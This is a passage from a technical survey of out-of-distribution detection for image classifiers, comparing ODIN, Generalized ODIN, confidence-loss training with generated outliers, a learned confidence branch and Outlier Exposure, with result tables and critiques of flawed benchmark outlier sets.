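The idea for the second component came from adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the score of the true class, whereas ODIN raises the score of the predicted class and so needs no label.

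For small ε, the effect is roughly

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the 1-norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. Suppose an image has only three pixels, with slopes of 2, −1 and 0.5. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score adds 3.5ε to the log score. An image with slopes of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2 gains only 1.2ε. If both images started with the same score, the first now has the higher one.

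The change helps only if in-distribution images have larger gradient norms than outliers. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images had larger norms than most of the outliers, and that this still tended to hold among images with the same softmax score. They offered no theory to explain this and left the question for further work. The approximation also becomes inaccurate when ε is too large, and large values made detection worse in their experiments.

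Later researchers used gradients more directly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which Yixuan Li co-authored, introduced GradNorm, a detector that uses the size of a gradient as its score. This is the gradient of the divergence between the network's output and a uniform distribution, taken with respect to the network's weights rather than the pixels.

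In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) doubted that the gradient itself explained how well gradient-based scores perform. GradNorm's score reduces to the size of the features that enter the last layer multiplied by the distance of the softmax probabilities from uniform. Both can be computed without a gradient. On six pairings of small image datasets, the distance from uniform alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, against 90.6% for GradNorm and 93.2% for the MSP. On ImageNet, multiplying the feature size by another score computed from the logits gave 87.9%, against 86.4% for GradNorm.

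This is good evidence that GradNorm does not need its gradients. It is less relevant to ODIN, because Igoe and colleagues did not test changes to the input, and ODIN's pixel gradient depends on every layer of the network.

### Results on photographs and noise

Liang and colleagues trained DenseNet and Wide ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The outliers came from TinyImageNet (10,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes), the scene collections LSUN and iSUN, and random noise. To match CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel format, the researchers either cut a small patch from each photograph or shrank the whole image. Other researchers later found flaws in the shrunken sets. The table gives selected results in percent. A lower FPR95 is better.

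| Network and training data | Outliers | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.7 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
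| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 | 83.0 | 97.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4 | 0.2 | 81.8 | 99.6 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 79.2 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 84.0 |

ODIN lowered FPR95 in every row, sometimes by a factor of eight or more. The paper's abstract cites the improvement from 34.7% to 4.3%. The reduction was also large on CIFAR-100 with resized TinyImageNet, but the DenseNet still misclassified 44% of the outliers as in-distribution.

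The gain depended heavily on the network. The Wide ResNet classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than the DenseNet, with an error rate of 3.7% against 4.8%, but ODIN accepted more than five times as many cropped TinyImageNet outliers with the Wide ResNet. ODIN hardly changed the Wide ResNet's AUROC on those outliers. On resized TinyImageNet, its AUPR with in-distribution images as the positive group fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings to minimise FPR95, so, unsurprisingly, this measure improved most.

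The chosen settings also show which component reduced the error. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best ε for cropped LSUN was zero, so temperature alone reduced FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1, so the input change alone reduced FPR95 from 95.4% to 0.2%. Salehi and colleagues judge that temperature generally helps more than the input change, which makes the noise result an exception.

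All of these tests used images. Liang and colleagues left speech and text to future work, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had warned against relying on images alone.

### A lower baseline than in the original paper

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 91% for the MSP on CIFAR-100 against scenes from SUN. Liang and colleagues reran the MSP on a Wide ResNet with the same architecture (40 layers deep and 4 times the standard width) and got AUROCs of 75.2% against resized LSUN scenes and 74.3% against iSUN.

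Accuracy can't explain the difference, because both classifiers had an error rate of 20.7%. The subject matter can't explain much of it for iSUN either, because iSUN is a subset of SUN. But the training recipes differed. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained for 50 passes through the data, with a learning rate that repeatedly restarted from a high value. The ODIN paper used 200 passes, with a learning rate that dropped tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150.

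The two groups may also have counted different images as normal. Liang and colleagues used the whole test set, while the 91% seems to have been calculated without misclassified images, which could account for about half of the gap. This would not explain the results on CIFAR-10, where the original AUROC was 95% and the rerun gave 82% on iSUN. Only about one CIFAR-10 test image in twenty is misclassified, so including those images should lower the AUROC by two or three points. The rest must come from training or from the selection and preparation of the images, and the two papers don't give enough information to separate these causes.

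ODIN raised the AUROC of the rerun CIFAR-100 classifier on iSUN from 74.3% to 84.3%. This is still lower than the AUROC the original paper reported for the plain MSP on a network of the same size and accuracy.

### Tuning on the outliers

The comparison with the MSP is also unequal because ODIN has parameters to tune, while the MSP has only a threshold. For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε on them, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images. An engineer who deploys a classifier usually has no sample of outliers to tune on, because it is hard to anticipate the inputs that matter most.

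Liang and colleagues answered this objection in an appendix by choosing the settings on one outlier dataset and testing ODIN on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 7.5% for six of the seven tuning sets, including both kinds of noise, and 14.9% for cropped LSUN, compared with 40.7% for the MSP. For the Wide ResNet, it ranged from 25.5% to 32.9%, compared with 45.6% for the MSP. They concluded that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant".

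That is a fair reading for these CIFAR-10 networks. The six results are identical because all six tuning sets led to the same settings, T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014.

The appendix has no such test for CIFAR-100, where the best settings varied more. For the DenseNet, T = 1000 worked best on every set of photographs and T = 1 on both kinds of noise, while the best ε ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038. Tuning on noise would therefore have turned off temperature scaling, and the paper doesn't report how the detector would then have done on photographs.

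Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, proposed a way to choose T and ε without outliers. They fixed T at 1000, since the benefit levels off well before that. For ε, they tried six values and kept the one that gave in-distribution validation images the highest average score after the input change. They reasoned that the change raises the scores of in-distribution images more than those of outliers, so a value that raises in-distribution scores a lot should also widen the gap.

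This version of ODIN worked on CIFAR-100 but not reliably on CIFAR-10. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with resized TinyImageNet as the out-of-distribution data, FPR95 fell from 77.7% with the MSP to 40.6% with ODIN. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 52.6% to 48.1%, with a standard deviation of 16 points over three training runs, and the average AUROC was slightly lower than the MSP's. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN had a lower AUROC than the MSP on all six sets of photographs. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the AUROC dropped from 87.7% to 63.9%.

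So the appendix's conclusion holds for the choice among outlier datasets, but removing the outliers can eliminate ODIN's advantage. The candidate values for ε may partly explain this. The smallest that Hsu and colleagues tried was 0.0025, while Liang and colleagues never chose more than 0.0016 for a CIFAR-10 network. However, the two groups may have scaled their pixels differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

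### A learned divisor in place of the temperature

*Generalized ODIN* also contains a more drastic change, which gives up ODIN's main convenience because it requires training a new classifier. Hsu and colleagues started from the observation that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the input is in-distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(class | in-distribution, x) = P(class and in-distribution | x) / P(in-distribution | x)

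For a strange image, both quantities on the right should be small. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, their ratio is 0.9, so the classifier looks confident even though the image is probably an outlier.

The network implements this division by computing each logit as hᵢ(x)/g(x). It computes g(x), a number between 0 and 1, from its own features, so g acts like a temperature that varies from image to image. Training uses only the ordinary class labels. The hope is that g will behave like the probability that an image is in-distribution, and hᵢ like the joint probability that it is in-distribution and belongs to class i. At test time, the detector uses either the largest hᵢ or g as its score.

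In the version that Hsu and colleagues found most robust, hᵢ measures the angle between the image's features and a learned direction for class i. This version, combined with their method for choosing ε, lowered FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet to 4.2% for CIFAR-10 and 6.7% for CIFAR-100, without using any outliers for tuning. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 77.0% to 75.9%.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledged that nothing in the training forces the two parts to take on their intended meanings. In another version, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, g alone gave an AUROC of 27% on Gaussian noise, meaning the noise usually received a higher g than real test images did. Extra regularization, a constraint on training that limits overfitting, raised the AUROC to 82%.

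### New classes in familiar-looking images

Most of the outliers in these tests differ from the training images in more than their class. They come from other datasets, and cropping or shrinking changes their appearance further. Liang and colleagues made a harder test from a single dataset by randomly splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as outliers.

ODIN barely helped, lowering the DenseNet's FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1% and raising its AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. It lowered the FPR95 of the two Wide ResNets by two and four points. On cropped TinyImageNet, by contrast, it had cut the same DenseNet's FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%.

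The result is more informative because Liang and colleagues again chose ODIN's settings using images from the outlier set, which let them fit the method to those outliers. For all three networks the best temperature was 1, and the best ε was 0.0002 or less, about a tenth of the best value for the DenseNet on most other outliers. With those settings ODIN is almost the same detector as the MSP. Raising the temperature, which had produced most of the improvement on other photographs, no longer helped.

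They illustrated the cause with an apple, which was among the training classes, and a red pepper, which was not. The network produced similar logits for both, with the second and third highest close to the top one. A high temperature helps detect outliers when their lower logits are bunched together, but that pattern was missing here.

Detection generally got worse as the out-of-distribution images got closer to the 80 training classes, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between sets of images. This distance was 0.43 for cropped LSUN, 0.12 for resized LSUN and 0.057 for the 20 held-out classes.

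The paper's tests of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, two datasets of similar photographs with different classes, gave mixed results. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 improved from 57.1% to 47.2% with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. With the datasets swapped, the figure fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. Liang and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from the CIFAR-10 classifier's higher accuracy, about 95% compared with 77%.

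Hsu and colleagues later tested new classes and new styles separately, on larger images. They used DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 kinds of object as photographs, sketches, infographics and quick doodles, and trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 of them. ODIN without outlier tuning easily detected doodles of those 173 classes, with an AUROC of 96.4%, compared with 78.8% for the MSP. Photographs of the other 172 classes were the hardest set to detect. The MSP had an AUROC of 75.1% on them, while ODIN and the detector with a learned divisor both had about 70%. All three accepted roughly 85% of these photographs at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

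## Detectors that retrain the classifier: generated outliers and a learned confidence score

The MSP and ODIN can only use differences between familiar and unfamiliar images that ordinary training leaves in a classifier's outputs. If an apple and a red pepper produce nearly the same logits, rescaling those logits won't separate them. In November 2017, five months after ODIN, *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee et al., 2017) changed the training instead. Its classifier also trains on outliers that a second network generates.

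### A penalty for confidence on outliers

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, −log P(y|x), where y is the correct class of image x. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. Lee and colleagues added a term for outliers and named the result the confidence loss:

loss = E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(·|x))]

E_in is the average over training images, E_out the average over outliers, and β a weight. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform:

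KL(U ‖ P) = −log K − (1/K) · Σ log P(class i | x)

It is zero when all classes are equally likely. For the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 it is 1.30, so if that image were an outlier, training would push the three logits together. The detector still applies a threshold to the MSP or to ODIN's score, but the classifier has now learned to spread its probability over the classes when an image is strange.

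The loss requires outliers for training, and nobody can collect every kind. Lee and colleagues tested which outliers to use on points in a plane, where two classes formed small clusters inside a large square. When they drew 100 outliers from the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident near the clusters. It was confident only on the clusters when they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square around them. They concluded that outliers near the training data are the most useful, because their effect might spread to everything further out.

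### Generating images near the edge of the data

Lee and colleagues adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks trained against each other, to make such outliers for photographs. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image is real. In an ordinary GAN, the generated images come to resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues wanted images close to the training data but outside its distribution, so they trained the classifier together with the GAN, in rounds of three updates.

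1. The discriminator learns to tell real training images from generated ones.
2. The generator learns to lower log(1 − D(x)) + β · KL(U ‖ P(·|x)) on its own images. The first part falls when the discriminator takes an image for real, and the second when the classifier spreads its probability evenly.
3. The classifier learns from the confidence loss, with real images in the cross-entropy and generated images as the outliers.

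Random noise could satisfy the KL term, and a copy of a training image could satisfy the other term, but their sum favours images that look roughly real and belong to no class in particular. In practice, a version trained on MNIST still produced some images that looked like digits.

Lee and colleagues' argument that the loop is guaranteed to converge doesn't hold. They wrote that the loop steadily lowers one shared objective, but the discriminator's update raises it. GANs are also known for unstable training.

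### Training outliers that differ from the test outliers

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer VGGNet, a convolutional network, on SVHN house numbers or on CIFAR-10 and used the MSP as the detector. They compared ordinary training, the confidence loss with one real dataset as outliers, and the confidence loss with generated outliers. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Training data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
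|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (the real outliers in training) | 52.6 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (the real outliers in training) | 86.3 | 0.2 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0 | 89.5 | 60.9 |

The house-number classifier, trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as its outliers, also rejected almost every photograph from TinyImageNet and LSUN. With the roles swapped, the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly, but it accepted slightly more TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs than a classifier with ordinary training. House numbers are a narrow kind of image, and a network can learn to recognise them without learning anything about other outliers.

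Generated outliers helped in every row. They worked slightly less well than real photographs for the SVHN detector. For the CIFAR-10 detector, they were much better than house numbers at detecting the two sets of photographs, but it still accepted 61% to 75% of outliers. An optional term that makes the generated images more varied lowered FPR95 on LSUN from 60.9% to 50.9% but raised it on SVHN from 74.6% to 86.8%.

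Training with generated outliers did not reduce classification accuracy, which rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on SVHN. For detection, the MSP on a classifier trained this way usually did better than ODIN on an ordinary one, and using ODIN on the retrained classifier did better still.

Lee and colleagues stressed that the version with a GAN trains on in-distribution data alone. However, they chose β, the learning rate and the batch size using 1,000 images set aside from each outlier dataset. The detector for LSUN was therefore tuned on LSUN, the same weakness as in ODIN's main experiments.

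Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) also challenged the claim that the effect of nearby outliers spreads outward, in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They repeated the experiment in two dimensions with outliers placed close around two clusters, and the classifier became highly confident again at many points far from the data. Far enough out, each logit of a network like VGGNet is a linear function of the input, so the gaps between logits usually keep growing with distance. This argument does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have fixed limits.

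They also questioned the evidence that the GAN finds the edge of the data. In the original demonstration, the classifier had trained on outliers near the data before the generator started, so it could guide the generator to them. Without that earlier training, the generated points covered only part of the edge and varied little, even after much tuning. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reported the same problem and instead made outliers by altering each training example, which covered the edge more evenly.

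Vernekar and colleagues preferred to give the classifier an extra "reject" class for outliers, which worked well in their two-dimensional experiment. Lee and colleagues had already tried this on CIFAR-10, using house numbers as the training outliers, with poor results. The extra class caught 99.6% of house numbers but fewer than 0.1% of LSUN photographs, while the confidence loss caught 10.5% of LSUN photographs. Vernekar and colleagues replied that the extra class needs training outliers that surround the data, which house numbers do not. They had no evidence of their own from higher dimensions and offered no guarantee that the extra class would work.

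### A branch that learns confidence from hints

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (February 2018), DeVries and Taylor trained the classifier without any outliers. They compared their method to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for doing so. A sensible student asks only when unsure, so the number of hints shows how confident the student was.

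The network gets a second output, the confidence branch, next to the one that predicts the class. The branch consists of one or more extra layers and produces a number c between 0 and 1. During training, c determines how much of the correct answer to mix into the prediction:

p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

Here p is the list of softmax probabilities, and y is the correct answer written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. At c = 1 the prediction stands as it is, and at c = 0 the correct answer replaces it. To stop the network from taking the answer every time, the loss includes a charge for low confidence:

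loss = −log p′(true class) + λ · (−log c)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2. Without a hint, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. With a hint at c = 0.5, the blended probability is 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51, and the penalty for the hint adds 0.07, for a total of 0.58. If the true class already has a probability of 0.95, the same hint raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.09.

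For a given probability p of the true class, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best value of c:

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With λ at 0.1, hints lower the loss only when p is below about 0.91. At p = 0.2, the best c is 0.11, which lowers the loss to 0.31. The branch has to produce c from the image without the label, so it can lower the loss only by learning which images the classifier tends to get wrong.

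One of three practical problems with the plain version of this scheme was that c often drifted to 1 for every image as training went on. DeVries and Taylor therefore set a budget for the average of −log c and adjusted λ after every update. λ rises when the average is above the budget, which penalizes hints more heavily, and falls when the average is below it. They used a budget of 0.3, and varying it between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference.

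The network could also rely on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so they gave hints for only half of the images in each batch. A large network eventually classifies every training image correctly, which leaves the confidence branch with no errors to learn from. To keep some images difficult, they cropped and flipped the training images and masked random patches.

At test time, the network receives no hints. The detector flags an image as out-of-distribution if the confidence score c is at or below a threshold. DeVries and Taylor also tried a version of ODIN's input perturbation that raises c instead of the softmax score.

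### Results against the MSP and ODIN

The table shows FPR95 in percent on five sets of photographs combined: the cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, plus iSUN. A single threshold applies to all five, as it would in practice.

| Network and training data | MSP | Branch | ODIN | Branch with input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, SVHN | 12.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 15.7 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
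| VGG13, SVHN | 14.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 40.9 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 36.1 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 18.9 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 41.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 11.2 |

The branch beat the MSP with every network. With the input change, it also beat ODIN, except with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where ODIN accepted half as many outliers. The branch alone, which takes one pass through the network, roughly matched ODIN on the other two CIFAR-10 networks. Both methods that change the input used held-out outliers to choose the size of the change. The extra output hardly affected accuracy, raising error rates by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and lowering them by about 0.1 on SVHN.

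An ordinary VGG13 in DeVries and Taylor's experiments had an error rate of 5.3% on CIFAR-10 and, with the MSP, accepted 41.9% of resized LSUN photographs. Lee and colleagues' 13-layer VGGNet had an error rate of almost 20% and accepted 86.0% of the photographs after ordinary training and 60.9% after training with generated outliers. Better ordinary training thus lowered the acceptance rate more than the GAN did, and it is unclear how much the GAN would add to a good classifier.

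### Misclassified images as stand-ins for outliers

A detector also needs a threshold, and choosing the best one requires outliers that an engineer may not have. DeVries and Taylor proposed using misclassified held-out images from the normal source instead. The engineer picks the threshold that best separates correct from incorrect predictions, then uses it to detect outliers.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 against the combined photographs, measuring the average of two error rates: the share of normal images flagged and the share of outliers accepted. When they chose the threshold using real outliers, the confidence branch's average error was 9.1% on VGG13, 9.7% on the Wide ResNet and 10.9% on the DenseNet. When they used misclassified images instead, it was 10.8%, 10.6% and 12.7%. The increase in error was small, but it made the branch worse than the MSP on the DenseNet, where the MSP had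 11.8%.

In every test, the misclassified images led to a higher threshold than real outliers would have. The detector therefore flags more normal images than necessary but misses fewer outliers, which is usually the safer mistake. This may not hold for other kinds of outlier, because a classifier may be more confident about some unfamiliar inputs than about its own errors.

### Costs and assumptions of retraining

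An engineer can add the MSP or ODIN to any finished classifier. Both retraining methods require the original training data and a full training run, and they produce a new classifier whose accuracy the engineer must check again. Someone who has only a trained network from another company can't use them. After training, each method needs only one pass per image, fewer than ODIN.

Lee and colleagues' method takes more computation than the other because it trains two more networks alongside the classifier. It also assumes that a GAN can produce convincing images of the relevant kind, and that a classifier that is uncertain about images near the training data will also be uncertain about images far from it.

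The confidence branch adds very little computation. It relies on the assumption that unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. Training doesn't test this assumption because it uses only familiar images. In a small experiment with two overlapping classes of points, the learned confidence score c was low where the classes mixed. Points there are ambiguous between known classes, which is the case Chow's rule addresses, but they are not novel.

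Later tests suggest that the branch is better at detecting errors than outliers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that learned confidence was among the best scores for detecting images misclassified by VGG networks, but other scores were better at detecting outliers. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark, the branch did better than the MSP on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100.

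### Outlier Exposure

In December 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced generated outliers with a large collection of real ones. For classifiers they minimised

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + λ · E_out[H(U; P(·|x))]

where H(U; P) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's probabilities. It equals KL(U ‖ P) + log K. Since log K is a constant, this is in effect Lee and colleagues' confidence loss, and the only real change is the source of the outliers.

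For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing all images that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images they used about 22,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out the usual 1,000, and for text they used Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned an ordinary trained classifier for ten passes through the data with images, or two with text. This takes much less computation than training a GAN, and 50,000 outlier images worked almost as well as the full collection.

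They chose λ using separate validation outliers, then tested one network on all the test outliers. The average AUROC of the MSP rose from 89% to 98% on CIFAR-10, from 73% to 88% on CIFAR-100 and from 67% to 91% on Places365, a dataset of large photographs of scenes. The AUROC also rose on text, which the makers of the earlier retraining methods had not tried, from 62% to 89% for film reviews and from 83% to 98% for newsgroup posts.

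Hendrycks and colleagues also reran both earlier retraining methods with their public code and then fine-tuned the resulting networks with Outlier Exposure. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. Training differed between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Training data | Earlier method | MSP | Earlier method | With Outlier Exposure added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Generated outliers | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
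| CIFAR-100 | Generated outliers | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence branch | 84.4 | 86.9 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence branch | 77.6 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Confidence branch | 65.3 | 63.4 | 90.6 |

The GAN added only about two points when a single network with default settings had to detect all outliers. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, it raised the share of normal images wrongly flagged from 32.3% to 37.3%. Outlier Exposure then cut that share to 11.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not run the GAN on larger images or text, because it could not generate them reliably.

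Variety among the training outliers mattered a good deal. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with CIFAR-10 as its outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the average AUPR rose from 78.5% with 10 outlier classes to 85.1% with 30, and barely rose after that. Normal images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern. The need for variety fits Lee and colleagues' result with house numbers, which are plentiful but all of one kind.

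Outliers close to the training data are useful but not sufficient. Editing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal text improved detection a lot, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial differences. But when training put more weight on the most difficult outlier images, the detector improved on the hardest test outliers and became slightly worse at recognising noise. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis, which resemble neither house numbers nor photographs.

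Outlier Exposure also helped models of the input distribution p(x), which Nguyen's group had hoped would give strange images a low probability. One such model, PixelCNN++, was trained on CIFAR-10 but usually gave images of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting them was only 16%. Fine-tuning with real outliers raised the AUROC to 76%.

The method needs a suitable collection of outliers, which is easier to find for everyday photographs than for specialised images. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an experiment in which the confidence branch, trained without outliers, beat Outlier Exposure in some tests.

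## How the early detectors did on outliers they were not built for

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from the datasets they tested it on, and Lee and colleagues did the same with their retrained classifier. From 2018, other researchers tested the early detectors on outliers not used in the tuning. Some also checked the standard outlier images and found faults that had made certain detectors look better than they were and others worse.

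### Tuning on one outlier set, testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, compared the MSP, ODIN, OpenMax and a range of older methods using a three-dataset design they called OD-test. The first dataset supplies the normal images. The second supplies example outliers, which are used to set the detector's threshold and any other parameters. The detector is then tested on a mix of normal images and outliers from the third dataset, which was not used in tuning. The researchers ran all 308 compatible combinations and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests on pairs of datasets.

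Liang and colleagues had tuned and tested their detector on different images from the same outlier dataset. This prevents a detector from memorising particular images, but not from learning what is peculiar to the dataset. If every image in the dataset is dark, for example, a brightness threshold will work perfectly on held-out images from it and fail on bright outliers from elsewhere. An engineer who collects example outliers before deployment will later meet outliers from other sources, so testing on a third dataset is closer to the real situation.

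A network trained directly to tell normal images from the example outliers showed this most clearly. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% on outliers from a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the example outliers, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. The MSP detector fits only a threshold, while ODIN fits three settings.

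Shafaei and colleagues used six sources of normal images, from MNIST digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs. On the simplest datasets, a detector that only measured raw-pixel distance to the nearest training images did at least as well as the others. With a single nearest neighbour, this detector beat the MSP on average over all the experiments, but on larger photographs it performed close to chance. ODIN did best there, but no method reached an average accuracy of 80%.

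Image size was only one cause. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, all the same size, but CIFAR-100 has more varied content. Switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 made the task about as hard as it was with the larger photographs. Shafaei and colleagues noted that MSP and ODIN both depend on the largest class output, which the number of classes directly affects.

PixelCNN++, a model of the input distribution, did worse than guessing in some of the tests.

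These accuracies are not comparable with the AUROCs in the original papers, because OD-test requires a fixed threshold. A detector can rank new outliers well and still get a poor accuracy if the threshold that suited the example outliers is wrong for the new ones. The requirement is fair because any real system has to use a threshold, but the results don't show how much of the failure came from the score rather than the threshold. Shafaei and colleagues also trained the classifiers with no augmentation except mirroring, which probably left them weaker than the ones in the ODIN paper. They left out detectors that depend on a GAN, including the one by Lee and colleagues, because they could not be sure of training those detectors fairly.

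### Resizing artefacts in the LSUN and TinyImageNet sets

Other researchers adopted Liang and colleagues' files of shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet photographs as standard outliers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) reported in *CSI* that the files contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing procedure. A detector could recognise the images by their texture alone.

They demonstrated this with a detector that has no neural network at all. It measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

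TV(x) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

The detector computes an image's total variation, which is the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels, and flags the image if the result is far from the average for the training images. A row of pixels with values 10, 12 and 11 has a total variation of 4 + 1 = 5, while a noisy row with values 10, 30 and 5 has a total variation of 400 + 625 = 1,025.

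With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this crude score detected both shrunken sets well and separated CIFAR-10 from the SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 85.9%. The MSP of an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 88.6% on the same pair, so a good result on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about classes.

Tack and colleagues then built replacements with a standard resizing function, and the crude score no longer worked on them. The table gives AUROC in percent for detectors on CIFAR-10. The MSP comes from a classifier trained on class labels. The other detectors use no labels and learn from transformed copies of the training images, for example by predicting how far an image has been rotated.

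| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Rotation | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and translation | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

The MSP lost one to three points, and the other detectors lost between four and twelve. Rotation, rotation with translation, and GOAD all beat the MSP on the original ImageNet images but did worse than it on the fixed ones. Resizing does not explain all of the change, because the replacements also contain different photographs. The new ImageNet set draws on 26 classes, while TinyImageNet has 200.

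Tack and colleagues did not re-test ODIN. Its results on resized LSUN and TinyImageNet come from the faulty files, so they may be too good. The result in the ODIN paper's abstract came from cropped photographs, so this fault can't explain it.

### Familiar objects among the ImageNet outliers

Tests on classifiers with the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a different fault: some of the "outlier" images showed objects from those classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), in *In or Out?*, found severe problems in most outlier datasets then used for ImageNet. In some, more than half of the images contained an object from one of the 1,000 classes. If an "outlier" photograph shows a dog of a breed that is one of the classes, a detector is right to accept it, but the test counts this as an error.

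Mislabelled outliers can greatly affect AUROC and FPR95. Suppose half of the outliers show familiar objects, and a perfect detector scores those images the same way as normal ones. It ranks normal images above all the real outliers but above the mislabelled ones only half the time, so its AUROC is 75%. Its FPR95 is 47.5%, because the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts 95% of the mislabelled half. A detector with a higher AUROC would have to be responding to something other than the objects, such as the style of the photographs.

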